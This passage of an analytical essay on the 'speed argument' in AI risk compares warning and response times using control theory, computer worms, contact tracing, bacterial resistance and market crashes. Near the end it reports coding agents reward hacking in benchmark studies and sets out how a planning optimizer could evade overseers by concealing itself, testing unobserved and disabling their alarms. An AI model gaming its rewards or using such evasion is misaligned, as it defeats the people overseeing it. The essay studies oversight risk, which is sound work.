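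Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too. A bank can buy a vault rated for how long it resists a cutting torch, but he thinks nobody can give a comparable figure for a firewall. In his network example, the detection system spots an attack in ten seconds. It then takes two minutes to alert someone, five for that person to get to where she can act, and two more to fix the problem, for a total exposure time of nine minutes and ten seconds. A detector ten times as fast would save nine seconds, while having someone already at the right desk would save five minutes. But he says that notification alone sometimes takes 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

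P in Schwartau's rule is almost the same as warning time, and D + R is almost the same as response time. The difference is that he measures from the start of the attack, while we measure from the first detectable sign. If an attacker works for an hour before leaving any trace, that hour counts toward both P and D. Subtracting it from both sides doesn't change which is larger, so the two versions of the rule agree.

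Schwartau's article opens with an example that raises the question of what counts as a reaction. During the Cold War, he says, the United States had roughly 18 to 22 minutes to launch its own missiles after a Soviet launch. But launching them would not have stopped the incoming ones. Once the Soviet missiles were in the air, it would have been too late to save the people in the target cities, whose only protection was that the threat of retaliation might prevent an attack.

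### Damage that doubles

Many harmful processes don't do damage at a steady rate. An infection produces more infected people, who infect others, so the damage grows in proportion to its current size. Let d be the smallest size that anyone could detect, X the size at the point of no return, and r the growth rate. If the process has size d at time zero, then at time t it has size

d·e^(rt)

It reaches the point of no return when this equals X. Dividing by d and taking logarithms gives the warning time:

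W = ln(X/d) / r

If X is a thousand times d, the process has to double about ten times to grow from d to X, because 2^10 is 1,024. The warning time is therefore about 100 minutes if the process doubles every ten minutes, and about 70 days if it doubles every week.

Now suppose that better instruments detect the process at a tenth of the previous size. It has to double another 3.3 times to cover the extra distance, which adds 33 minutes in the fast case and 23 days in the slow one. Slowing the growth can be worth more:

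| Doubling time | Warning time | With tenfold better detection | With growth half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 133 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 1 day | 10 days | 13 days | 20 days |
| 1 week | 70 days | 93 days | 140 days |

Overseers who need two hours to respond would succeed against the fastest process only with the new instruments. If they needed three hours, they would fail with either set of instruments, but halving the growth rate would let them succeed. Better detection alone would help as much only if the instruments were a thousand times better. Making society robust enough to survive ten times as much damage would add the same 3.3 doublings as tenfold better detection.

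Earlier detection helps much less when the damage grows at a steady rate. In the example of one unit a minute, detecting the problem at a tenth of a unit instead of one unit adds less than a minute to a warning time of almost 17 hours.

Doubling also makes the danger hard to judge from the damage so far. Fifty minutes into the 100-minute example, the damage is only 3% of what it will be at the point of no return. After 90 minutes, with ten minutes left, it is about half.

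The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but growth rates rarely stay constant for long. An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, and if it would stop growing before it reaches X anyway, there is no point of no return. Growth can also speed up, for example when selection favours variants that spread faster, and then the formula overstates the warning time. It is most useful early on, while an epidemic still has plenty of people to infect or a fire has plenty of fuel.

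Estimating X is harder, but control engineering suggests one way to do it. An unstable system runs away if nobody corrects it. Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable* that no controller with limited power can stabilize such a system from every starting point. If a disturbance is large enough, the system will keep running away even with the controls at full strength.

For example, if crews can put out five hectares of forest fire an hour and the fire grows by 10% an hour, they can beat it only while it covers less than 50 hectares. Beyond that, it grows by more than five hectares an hour. If someone can first spot the fire at half a hectare, the formula gives a warning time of about 46 hours. If the fire grows by 20% an hour instead, the limit falls to 25 hectares and the warning time to under 20 hours. Doubling the growth rate cuts the warning time by more than half because it also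 reduces the largest fire the crews can control.

Stein describes the same thing in simulations of the X-29, an experimental American plane with forward-swept wings. The plane responded normally to small commands from the pilot. Once the commands were large enough to move the control surfaces at their maximum speed, a slightly larger one made the plane diverge. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable by design, crashed while landing on an early test flight in February 1989. According to the press reports Stein had seen, the hardware worked, but the control program became unstable when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

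The warning-time formula doesn't include foresight, which supports the speed argument. Someone could also estimate X, d and r beforehand, as the strong version requires. Simulations of how to contain computer worms depend on the same race between growth and response. But an optimizer with foresight could change the inputs, and one that conceals itself until it is past X reduces the warning time to zero.

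### Steering with old information

The conditions so far apply when overseers need to halt the process once. Often they want to keep it running within bounds, as a pilot does with an unstable plane or a central bank with an economy. Delay is a greater problem in these cases, because every correction is based on information that is out of date.

The simplest mathematical model has a deviation x that grows at rate a and an overseer who pushes back in proportion to what she observes. If her observations are τ old by the time her correction takes effect, then

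dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The first term is the growth, and the second is her correction, with strength k. Without a delay, she can stabilize the system with any k larger than a. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that no value of k works if the delay τ is 1/a or more.

A stronger correction works only with a shorter delay. When a plane's nose is rising, an old reading understates how far it has risen, so a gentle correction may be too weak. A strong correction brings the nose down, but the readings still show it too high for a while after it is level, so the pilot keeps pushing until it points at the ground. Then she makes the same mistake in the other direction. By Kunisch and Rodrigues' formula, the longest tolerable delay is 0.94/a when the correction is 10% stronger than the growth, 0.60/a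 when it is twice as strong, and 0.15/a when it is ten times as strong.

The limit of 1/a is about 1.4 doubling times. If a deviation doubles every ten minutes, someone who steers by simple proportional correction needs information less than about 14 minutes old. For a process that doubles every week, the limit is about ten days. In the earlier example, which also had a ten-minute doubling time, overseers had 100 minutes to halt the process, so they could easily be too slow to steer it but still fast enough to shut it down.

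This limit applies only when overcorrecting does harm. Officials can end a bird flu outbreak on a farm by culling every bird. They may cull more than necessary, at some cost to the farmer, but this doesn't create an opposite problem they then have to correct. A pilot can't safely overreact, and neither can a company that wants its AI system to keep working.

The delay also has no limit if the system would settle down by itself. Control theorists call the longest delay that a controller can tolerate its delay margin. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that the best achievable margin for a stable system is infinite, because the system settles even if the controller does nothing. This is another reason it matters how many harmful processes stop without help.

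Engineers like to stay well away from the theoretical limits. Stein's rule of thumb for unstable planes is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate at which the plane diverges. Bandwidth here is roughly how rapid a change the sensors, computers and control surfaces can follow accurately. The X-29's bandwidth was less than seven times its rate of divergence, and it flew only because the designers got an exemption from the usual safety margins. An overseer who can only just meet the condition aτ < 1 should probably not feel safe either, although bandwidth is not the same as delay.

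An unstable system also has to be steered continuously, whereas an overseer with an off switch has to succeed only once. If the X-29's control system had failed in flight, the plane would have started to diverge within a fraction of a second. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation. Designers therefore install several copies of the controller, so that the majority output overrides a faulty copy. That doesn't protect against a design error that all the copies share, so the X-29 carried three backup channels with different, simpler control laws. Human institutions can also share an error, for instance if several regulators rely on the same test.

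### What the overseer can gain from prediction

An overseer can use an old reading to estimate where the system is now. To do this, she needs to know how old the reading is, how the system behaves, and which of her earlier corrections have yet to take effect. She can then base her next correction on the estimate instead of the old reading.

Kunisch and Rodrigues tested this method in simulations of a substance that spreads, drifts and grows across a square, with eight sensors and eight devices to push it back. Corrections that worked without a delay made the system unstable when the delay was long enough. Basing the corrections on predictions made the system stable again with the same delay. With a perfect model and perfect measurements, the limit of aτ < 1 would not apply.

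Real measurements contain errors, and a small error in the overseer's estimate of the present state grows by a factor of e^(aτ) over a delay of τ. That factor is 2.7 when aτ is 1, which may be tolerable, but it is 20 when aτ is 3 and about 22,000 when aτ is 10.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that a cleverer method cannot avoid this effect. They analyse someone balancing a stick on her hand by eye, with a delay τ of about 0.3 seconds between seeing the stick move and correcting it. Whatever strategy her brain uses, in the worst case it amplifies the errors in what she sees by at least e^(τp), where p is the rate at which the stick falls away from upright. Shorter sticks fall faster, so by their formula the factor is at least 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and almost 7 for one a quarter of that length. Shorter sticks are therefore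 harder to balance, which is easy to check with an extendable pointer. Practice helps, partly because it shortens the delay.

The model can also be wrong about the growth rate. If an overseer underestimates it by a tenth, her prediction is about 26% too low when aτ is 3, and the true size is 2.7 times her prediction when aτ is 10. The overseer's foresight can therefore make up for a moderate delay, but it is a poor substitute for a faster response when the process doubles many times before her correction arrives.

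This means that response time alone doesn't describe an overseer well. If two agencies face the same epidemic with the same delays, a better model can let one keep control when the other can't. This doesn't refute the strong version of the speed argument, which is about the optimizer's foresight.

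## Fast processes without foresight: worms, epidemics, bacteria and markets

One real catastrophe in which nothing planned ahead is enough to establish the weak version of the speed argument. Computer worms are a good place to look for one, because researchers have measured both how fast worms spread and how slowly people reacted. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines on a network without anyone opening a file. Once somebody releases it, it follows the same fixed rules on every machine it reaches.

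### Code-Red

The Code-Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reconstructs its spread from monitors on unused parts of the Internet. A security firm announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A version without that defect began spreading on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute.

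The owners had already had three weeks to install the repair. *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that most machines kept the flaw for sixteen days after the outbreak, and thousands still had it six weeks later. Many owners probably didn't know they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests that the infected machines were office computers that people switched off when they went home.

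In the last week of July, the press predicted that the worm would return on 1 August, but the coverage didn't help much. The number of repaired machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. The repaired share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned, at about 275,000 addresses.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the infected population doubled about every 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to 360,000 takes fewer than nineteen doublings, and sixteen days allows more than 600. Owners would have been too slow even if they had acted ten times faster.

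People did not end the first outbreak either. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight and attack the White House website instead, and defenders easily avoided the attack. Recovery costs for Code-Red and its successors were later estimated at $2.6 billion, but Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, reported no significant damage to the infected computers. Restarting a computer removed the worm, although many machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

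### How fast containment has to be

Defenders who can't repair machines in time can still block the traffic between infected and healthy ones. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues used simulations to work out how quickly they would have to do it. They started from a standard model of epidemics, in which i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

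Here β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. While i is small, the growth is exponential at rate β. Later, most attempts land on machines that already have the worm, so the curve flattens into an S shape. It has the equation

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. With the paper's figures for Code-Red, each infected machine finds a new victim about once every 20 minutes at the start.

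Average infection rates can mislead a defender, because a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early gets a head start. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but a defender who wanted to be 95% sure had to plan for 80%. The paper's later results all use the 95% standard.

Moore and colleagues define reaction time as the time needed to detect the malicious activity, pass the information to everyone involved in the defence, and activate the defence. This is nearly the same as response time, except that their simulation measures reaction time from the infection itself. They counted a defence as completely effective if the worm reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

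They compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected, so defenders have to repeat it for every new infection. Content filtering recognises the worm itself and blocks every copy, wherever it comes from. Against Code-Red, blacklisting works only if defenders react within 20 minutes, while filtering works if they react within two hours.

The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the time an infected machine takes to find its next victim. A faster blacklist cuts off each machine before it has infected, on average, one other. If the blacklist takes two hours, the worm infects every vulnerable machine within the day. Filtering can start later because it stops the worm everywhere at once. The warning-time formula describes this case, in which the worm spreads freely until the filter comes on, and gives about 2.7 hours for growth from one machine to 1%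 of the total. The paper's deadline for filtering is shorter, partly because it allows for worms that by chance spread faster than average.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If each infected machine makes 100 attempts a second instead of Code-Red's ten, holding the infection to 10% requires blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering has to start within two minutes.

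These deadlines assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also simulated a more realistic defence, in which only the 100 largest Internet providers filter traffic. Together they cover 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reaches 18% of the vulnerable machines, even if the providers react in under a second, because it keeps spreading along the other 0.3% of paths.

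The simulated Code-Red spread faster than the real one, doubling in about 14 minutes instead of 37, partly because the simulation assumes that every attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeds instantly. At the real worm's measured rate, the deadlines would be about 53 minutes for blacklisting and a little over five hours for filtering. Moore and colleagues thought that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours, so people working by hand would have missed both deadlines.

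### Slammer

Eighteen months later, the Slammer worm spread much faster than Code-Red had. It began spreading shortly before 12:30 a.m. New York time on Saturday, 25 January 2003, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infections, and the true number was probably higher. A patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for about six months.

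Many network operators blocked Slammer within an hour, which is quick given that they had to diagnose the problem in the middle of the night. Conditions were also unusually good, because the worm's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel so few people needed that blocking it did little harm. But the worm had already infected almost every machine it could by the time the earliest filters came on, so they relieved the congestion and prevented hardly any infections.

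The model in *Internet Quarantine* gives a rough estimate of how fast a response would have had to be. In the early phase, each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, each would have found a new victim about every 14 seconds. To hold the infection to 1% of those machines, a universal filter would have had to come on within about a minute and a half, which is faster than any human procedure could have managed.

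Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with copies of itself. It carried no destructive instructions, but the flooding caused flight cancellations, disabled cash machines and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. After about three minutes, the worm's growth rate fell because its copies were competing for network capacity.

### Contact tracing

Epidemics spread far more slowly than worms but have killed far more people. Epidemiologists track an epidemic by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 1.2, 100 cases lead to about 620 in the tenth round of infection, and if it is 0.8, they lead to about 11.

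Contact tracing tries to push the average number of people each patient infects below 1. Health workers ask each new patient whom they have been near, then find those people and quarantine them. As with blacklisting, the tracers have to act in time on each case separately, and they fail overall if the average patient infects more than one other person before the tracers reach them.

*Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) models day by day how the virus spreads while contacts are being traced. Without restrictions, each infected person in the model infects 2.5 others on average. Physical distancing, assumed to cut close contacts by 40% and casual ones by 70%, lowers this to 1.2. The model also includes two delays. The testing delay runs from a patient's first symptoms to a positive result and isolation, and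 the tracing delay runs from that result to the quarantine of the patient's contacts.

If health workers test 80% of symptomatic cases and trace 80% of contacts, all without delay, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. If testing is delayed by three days or more, the number stays at 1 or above even if they test everyone with symptoms and find every contact instantly.

The deadline is so short because about 40% of transmission in the model happens before symptoms appear, so the disease can spread before even the fastest clinic diagnoses a case. With instant tracing, health workers prevent about 80% of the onward infections from a diagnosed case if the test result is immediate, 42% if it takes three days, and only 5% if it takes a week.

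The three-day limit depends on the reproduction number of 1.2 that Kretzschmar and colleagues assume, and a disease that spread faster would leave less time. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) called it a mathematical truth that tracing must be fast, but added that the importance of speed in the United Kingdom would depend on things the study left out, such as how soon people seek a test and how well they comply.

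The evidence from real programmes is much weaker than the evidence from models. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, combined 18 modelling studies and 14 observational ones. The models consistently showed that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the disease and that slower tracing could only slow it down. The observational studies pointed the same way, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. Another review, *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, found that tracing may still be effective when it is delayed by up to three days after diagnosis. This is compatible with the limit found by Kretzschmar and colleagues, which applies to the delay before diagnosis.

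Contact tracers could therefore, in principle, have kept up with the virus. Three days is a demanding but possible target for a health service, whereas 90 seconds was impossible for a network operator. In most countries the tracers still fell behind. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and it stopped being an emergency mainly because populations acquired immunity through vaccination and infection, not because tracing caught up.

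### Bacteria on a large plate

Unlike worms, which never get better at spreading, bacteria get better at surviving, and Baym, Lieberman and colleagues built an experiment that makes this visible. *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016) describes a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, divided into bands. The outer bands contained no antibiotic. From there the dose rose about tenfold with each band toward the middle, where the dose of one drug, trimethoprim, was 3,000 times what would stop ordinary *E. coli*.

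The researchers put bacteria at the edges and photographed the plate at intervals. The bacteria swam inward until they reached a dose too high for them to grow. After a while, a mutant that could tolerate the next band appeared at the boundary. Its descendants spread across that band, with no competition from the bacteria behind them, and stopped at the next boundary.

The bacteria reached the highest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days. In a similar plate with ciprofloxacin, where the highest dose was 20,000 times the normal limit, they took 12 days. The survivors tolerated about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment with a third drug, ampicillin, which gave a similar result within nine days. Those bacteria became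 about as resistant as bacteria from patients.

This is blind search in the strict sense. When Baym and colleagues left out the intermediate bands, the bacteria could not get from no antibiotic to the highest dose. Some partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had seeped across the boundary, but they got no further. With a suitable intermediate band, the bacteria reached the highest dose. The mutations needed for the final resistance were possible all along, but each step had to be useful when it occurred, as with the backward retina.

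Blind search also left some mutants trapped behind the advancing front, even though they were more resistant than the bacteria leading it. Their less resistant relatives surrounded them and had eaten the food nearby. The researchers, who could see the whole plate, moved a few of these mutants ahead of the front, where they grew at a dose that the front itself could not survive.

Searching faster didn't necessarily help, either. In at least six separate lineages, a gene for correcting copying errors broke, and the bacteria began to accumulate mutations much faster. But these lineages reached the highest dose at about the same time as the others. Most of the extra mutations seem to have done nothing useful.

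Nobody was trying to stop these bacteria, so the experiment itself has no response time. In a hospital, the response might be to switch drugs, which can take a few days once a doctor suspects resistance, or to develop a new drug, which takes years. The ten days on the plate are longer than a switch takes and far shorter than developing a drug takes. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, a study with a smaller version of the plate, notes, however, that such experiments use a single laboratory strain and leave out the exchange of genes between bacteria. That exchange spreads much of the resistance in real infections, so resistance can arise outside the laboratory by quicker routes than the plate allows.

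### Crashes in automated markets

People in financial markets plan ahead, but some of the markets' fastest failures were not the result of anyone's plan. *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on people and machines that interact in large numbers, argues that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce harmful results when many of them depend on one another. Its examples include financial crashes.

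On 6 May 2010, a large American investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The official account of these events is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

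The contract lost more than 5% of its value in about four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile the selling had spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, some as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

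The Flash Crash is a fair but not pure example of danger without foresight. The selling program had no model of how its own orders would affect the price, but a trader's deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

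Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, is a cleaner case. On 1 August 2012, it began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, old, disused code started running on that server and kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

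Knight had warning before those 45 minutes began. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, the first an hour and a half early. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When staff did respond, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. The damage ended when Knight stopped the system from sending orders. The company needed a rescue by investors within days, but the market as a whole was barely affected.

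Many smaller events end before anyone could read an email. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched share-price data from January 2006 to February 2011 for spikes and crashes. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, as Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind* explains. They found 18,520 that lasted less than a second and a half, about 14 per trading day.

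The number of events rose sharply as their duration fell below human reaction time. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit the market enters a different regime, in which crowds of competing programs drive prices without human involvement. Johnson says in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, that the fastest programs are relatively simple because simpler programs can process information faster. Their simplicity makes them likely to do the same thing at the same time.

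The evidence that crowds of machines caused these events is weaker than the evidence that the events happened. Braun and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied events of the same kind and found that a single large order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of them. One order that uses up all the nearby offers can move a price very quickly without any interaction between programs. Braun and colleagues also found that such orders are more common during financial crises, which would explain why the number of events rose around the 2008 crash. Johnson told Gizmodo that this rise strongly suggested a connection between what happens in fractions of a second and the wider market.

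Most of these events ended before anyone could respond, and in nearly all cases no one needed to. This matters more for the speed argument, because an event too short for anyone to stop may also be too short to do much harm.

### Fast processes and fast optimizers

Worms and crashes are poor examples of optimizers. Code-Red had a high growth rate, but its search rate was zero because copying did not change it. Moore and colleagues found that two mistakes in Slammer's routine for selecting new targets kept each copy from ever trying large parts of the Internet. Every copy inherited the mistakes, and nothing in the worm's spread could correct them. A later version of Code-Red did spread faster, but presumably a person made that change.

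A worm might still count as an optimizer in Yudkowsky's broad sense, since it reliably produces one improbable outcome, the infection of nearly every vulnerable machine. It resembles Grace's rule-following tidying machine in that respect. Knight's server doesn't qualify even in this sense, because it repeated an instruction long after anyone wanted it to.

One filter could have stopped every copy of Code-Red because the copies were all alike. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm took a different form on every machine, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. For Code-Red, this variation alone would have cut the deadline for responding from two hours to 20 minutes, even without any selection of the variants that work best.

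Bacteria also adapt through selection. On Baym and colleagues' plate, a dose that stopped every bacterium one day could be harmless to their descendants a few days later. Overseers of such a process have to find new responses at least as quickly as the old ones stop working. An optimizer without foresight can therefore be dangerous even if each response arrives in time. We can learn little about that danger from worms or market crashes.

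Pandemics fall between simple replication and optimization. A virus spreads by copying itself, as a worm does, but it also mutates, and selection favours the variants that spread best. During COVID-19, this selection took months, while cases could double in days. Most of the early damage came from the virus's rapid spread, and the virus became more of an optimizer as the pandemic went on.

### Why the damage stayed limited

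In most of these cases the warning time was shorter than the response time, so the overseers acted too late, but civilization survived. The amount of harm depended on what each process could reach and what it did there.

The worms could reach only a small part of the Internet. Code-Red could infect only machines with one particular flaw, which occupied about one in 12,000 of the Internet's possible addresses. Knight's server was also limited, because it could trade only with Knight's money. Moore and colleagues warned, however, that a single flaw in a popular program can expose millions of machines, so the limit on worms gives less protection as more people rely on the same software.

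Much of the harm was also reversible, partly through luck. People restarted their computers, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. But Code-Red could easily have destroyed the data on every machine it infected, and Moore and Shannon wrote that everyone should be uncomfortable with how much the Internet's stability depended on luck "rather than proactive diligence". With a few destructive instructions added, the worm would have done far more damage, and defenders would have had no more warning.

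The S-shaped curve of fast growth always flattens eventually, but sometimes too late to prevent most of the harm. Slammer's own traffic congested the network and slowed its spread, yet the worm still infected nearly every machine it could. An epidemic may likewise slow down only after most people have had the disease.

Pandemics are the best evidence for the weak version. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. The bacterium that caused it had no foresight, and nobody at the time understood the disease well enough to stop it. If that counts as a catastrophe, the weak version is true. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, though, the catastrophe was recoverable, because Europe's population eventually grew back.

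No process without foresight has yet caused human extinction, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. However likely extinction was in past centuries, anyone alive to check would find that it hadn't happened.

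## What foresight adds that speed does not

The Black Death supports only the weak version of the speed argument. The strong version holds that a planner and a blind process with the same warning and response times are equally dangerous. Critics can object that planning makes a process faster, overcomes obstacles that trial and error cannot, and lets a process interfere with its own overseers. The first point is true but does not refute the strong version, and the other two are stronger objections.

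### Trials in a model

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that people gain knowledge much as evolution produces animals, by blind variation and selective retention. They produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. The chapter on thought in *Without Miracles* presents Campbell's view as "substitute trial and error". For example, someone can turn a sofa around in her head to see whether it will fit through a door before she lifts it.

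In the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point with a series of imaginary creatures. His Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour from birth, and the ones with the wrong behaviour die. His Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model, so they can reject a fatal action without trying it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected foresight to speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In natural selection, he wrote, the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster still. If a trial takes a day in the world and a second in a model, an optimizer can run 86,400 trials in the model in the time it takes to run one in the world.

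Some writers dispute that thinking is trial and error in the head. Gabora (2013) objects that drawing one sketch changes the criteria by which an artist judges the next, so Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* were not a generation of competing variants from which he selected. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky complains about people who call both natural selection and intelligence "evolutionary", since he considers them almost completely different.

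The speed argument depends on whether a process rejects options before it acts on them, however it comes up with the options. Suppose a hacker's program guesses passwords at random. If it types each guess into a bank's login page, it is blind. If the hacker has stolen a copy of the file against which the bank checks passwords, the program can test its guesses on the copy and log in once, with the right one. The guesses are still random, but the program now has foresight, in the sense that it compares consequences before acting. Many of the fast blind optimizers that people imagine in software would have this kind of foresight, because software is often easiest to test on other software.

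Much of what we call foresight is a way of searching faster. This makes warning and response times harder to estimate, though it is no objection to the strong version, which takes those times as given. Estimating how soon the hacker will get in, for example, requires knowing whether he has the file and whether it is up to date.

### Steps that pay off only together

Suppose a harmful result takes k steps, which achieve nothing until all of them are in place, and a random attempt has a 1/1,000 chance of getting any one step right. Blind search then needs about 1,000^k attempts to get every step right at once. If each step achieved something by itself, the search could keep the first step and move on to the next, and it would need only about 1,000 × k attempts.

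| Steps | Attempts if they pay off only together | Time at one attempt a second | Time at a million a second | Time at one a second if each step pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | a thousandth of a second | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | 12 days | 1 second | 33 minutes |
| 3 | 1 billion | 32 years | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years | 12 days | 67 minutes |

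Since a million is 1,000 squared, running the search a million times faster lets it find combinations only two steps longer in the same time. In 12 days, the slow search finds a combination of two steps and the fast one finds a combination of four.

A planner who tries random combinations in his head goes through the same trillion possibilities, only faster. He avoids this by knowing how the steps fit together. A thief who wants a painting can work backward from it and see that he needs a key, a copy of the guards' timetable, a van and a buyer. If he considers 1,000 ways of getting each, he has 4,000 ideas to go through. Extra speed would not reduce the number of possibilities in this way. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those years in under nine hours, and most people would expect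 it to have learned very little.

An agent that plans ahead can still miss rewards that lie beyond the steps it considers. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves this for an agent that looks k steps ahead. The agent comes to a series of forks, each with a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives a reward in the first k steps, but the good one gives a reward on the next step. The agent can't tell them apart, so if its rule of thumb favours the decoy, it takes the decoy every time and gets no reward. In a task of 101 steps, such an agent looking four steps ahead would miss all 20 rewards that an agent able to see the whole task could collect.

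Defenders of the strong version can reply that many dangerous outcomes have a payoff at every step, as in the last column of the table. Each machine the Slammer worm infected helped it spread. A firm saves money each time it cuts spending on safety, and can end up with a dangerous factory without planning it. Here, trial and error may work nearly as well as planning.

The bacteria on Baym and colleagues' plate are evidence for both sides, since they reached the highest dose in stages but could not reach it in one jump. Doctors exploit this limit by treating tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium that resists one drug still dies from the others. With one copying error per hundred million bases, two particular mutations arise together in about one division in 10^16. Even a billion bacteria dividing every 20 minutes would take nearly 400 years to produce this pair. The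 real wait can be much shorter, because a bacterium may acquire one of the mutations harmlessly and pass it on, or because a patient may take only one of the drugs for a while, which lets bacteria that resist only that drug survive.

It is unclear how many feared catastrophes have gaps of this kind. The best evidence about AI comes from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not have wanted. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave coding agents tasks lasting many hours. Some of their attempted hacks took 30 to 40 steps or more, and they typically used far less computation than honest work on the same task. Random actions would be unlikely to produce such long hacks, but many of the steps were probably easy or useful by themselves, so the number of steps is weak evidence of how much foresight the hacks needed.

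*SpecBench* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may not depend mainly on foresight. Its measure of reward hacking rises with the size of the program an agent has to write, from at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines to as much as 100 for those over 25,000. The paper attributes the increase mostly to the growing number of ways the parts of a large program can interact. Less capable models also hacked more, whereas one would expect them to hack less if hacking mainly took clever planning.

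### Evading the overseers

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by gradually pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons come out with a delay. A slightly more reactive pile would have doubled every tenth of a second and completed 14 doublings in 1.4 seconds. Neither pile has foresight, but the faster one could have turned the experiment into a disaster, as the speed argument predicts.

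But Yudkowsky also points out that a rational agent would look for a way around a control rod that obstructed its plans. Fermi didn't have to worry about this, because uranium bricks don't push the rod out again when someone pushes it back in, or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons.

A planner can get around its overseers in several ways. It can experiment where nobody will notice, for example by guessing passwords against a stolen file, which leaves no trace at the bank. A thousand wrong guesses on the bank's login page would lock the account and probably alert someone. It can hide the early signs of what it is doing, or wait until the overseers are busy or weak. It can also attack the overseers' ability to respond. Schwartau's jewel robbers had 121 seconds before the police arrived, but they would have had all night if they had known about the alarm and cut its line first.

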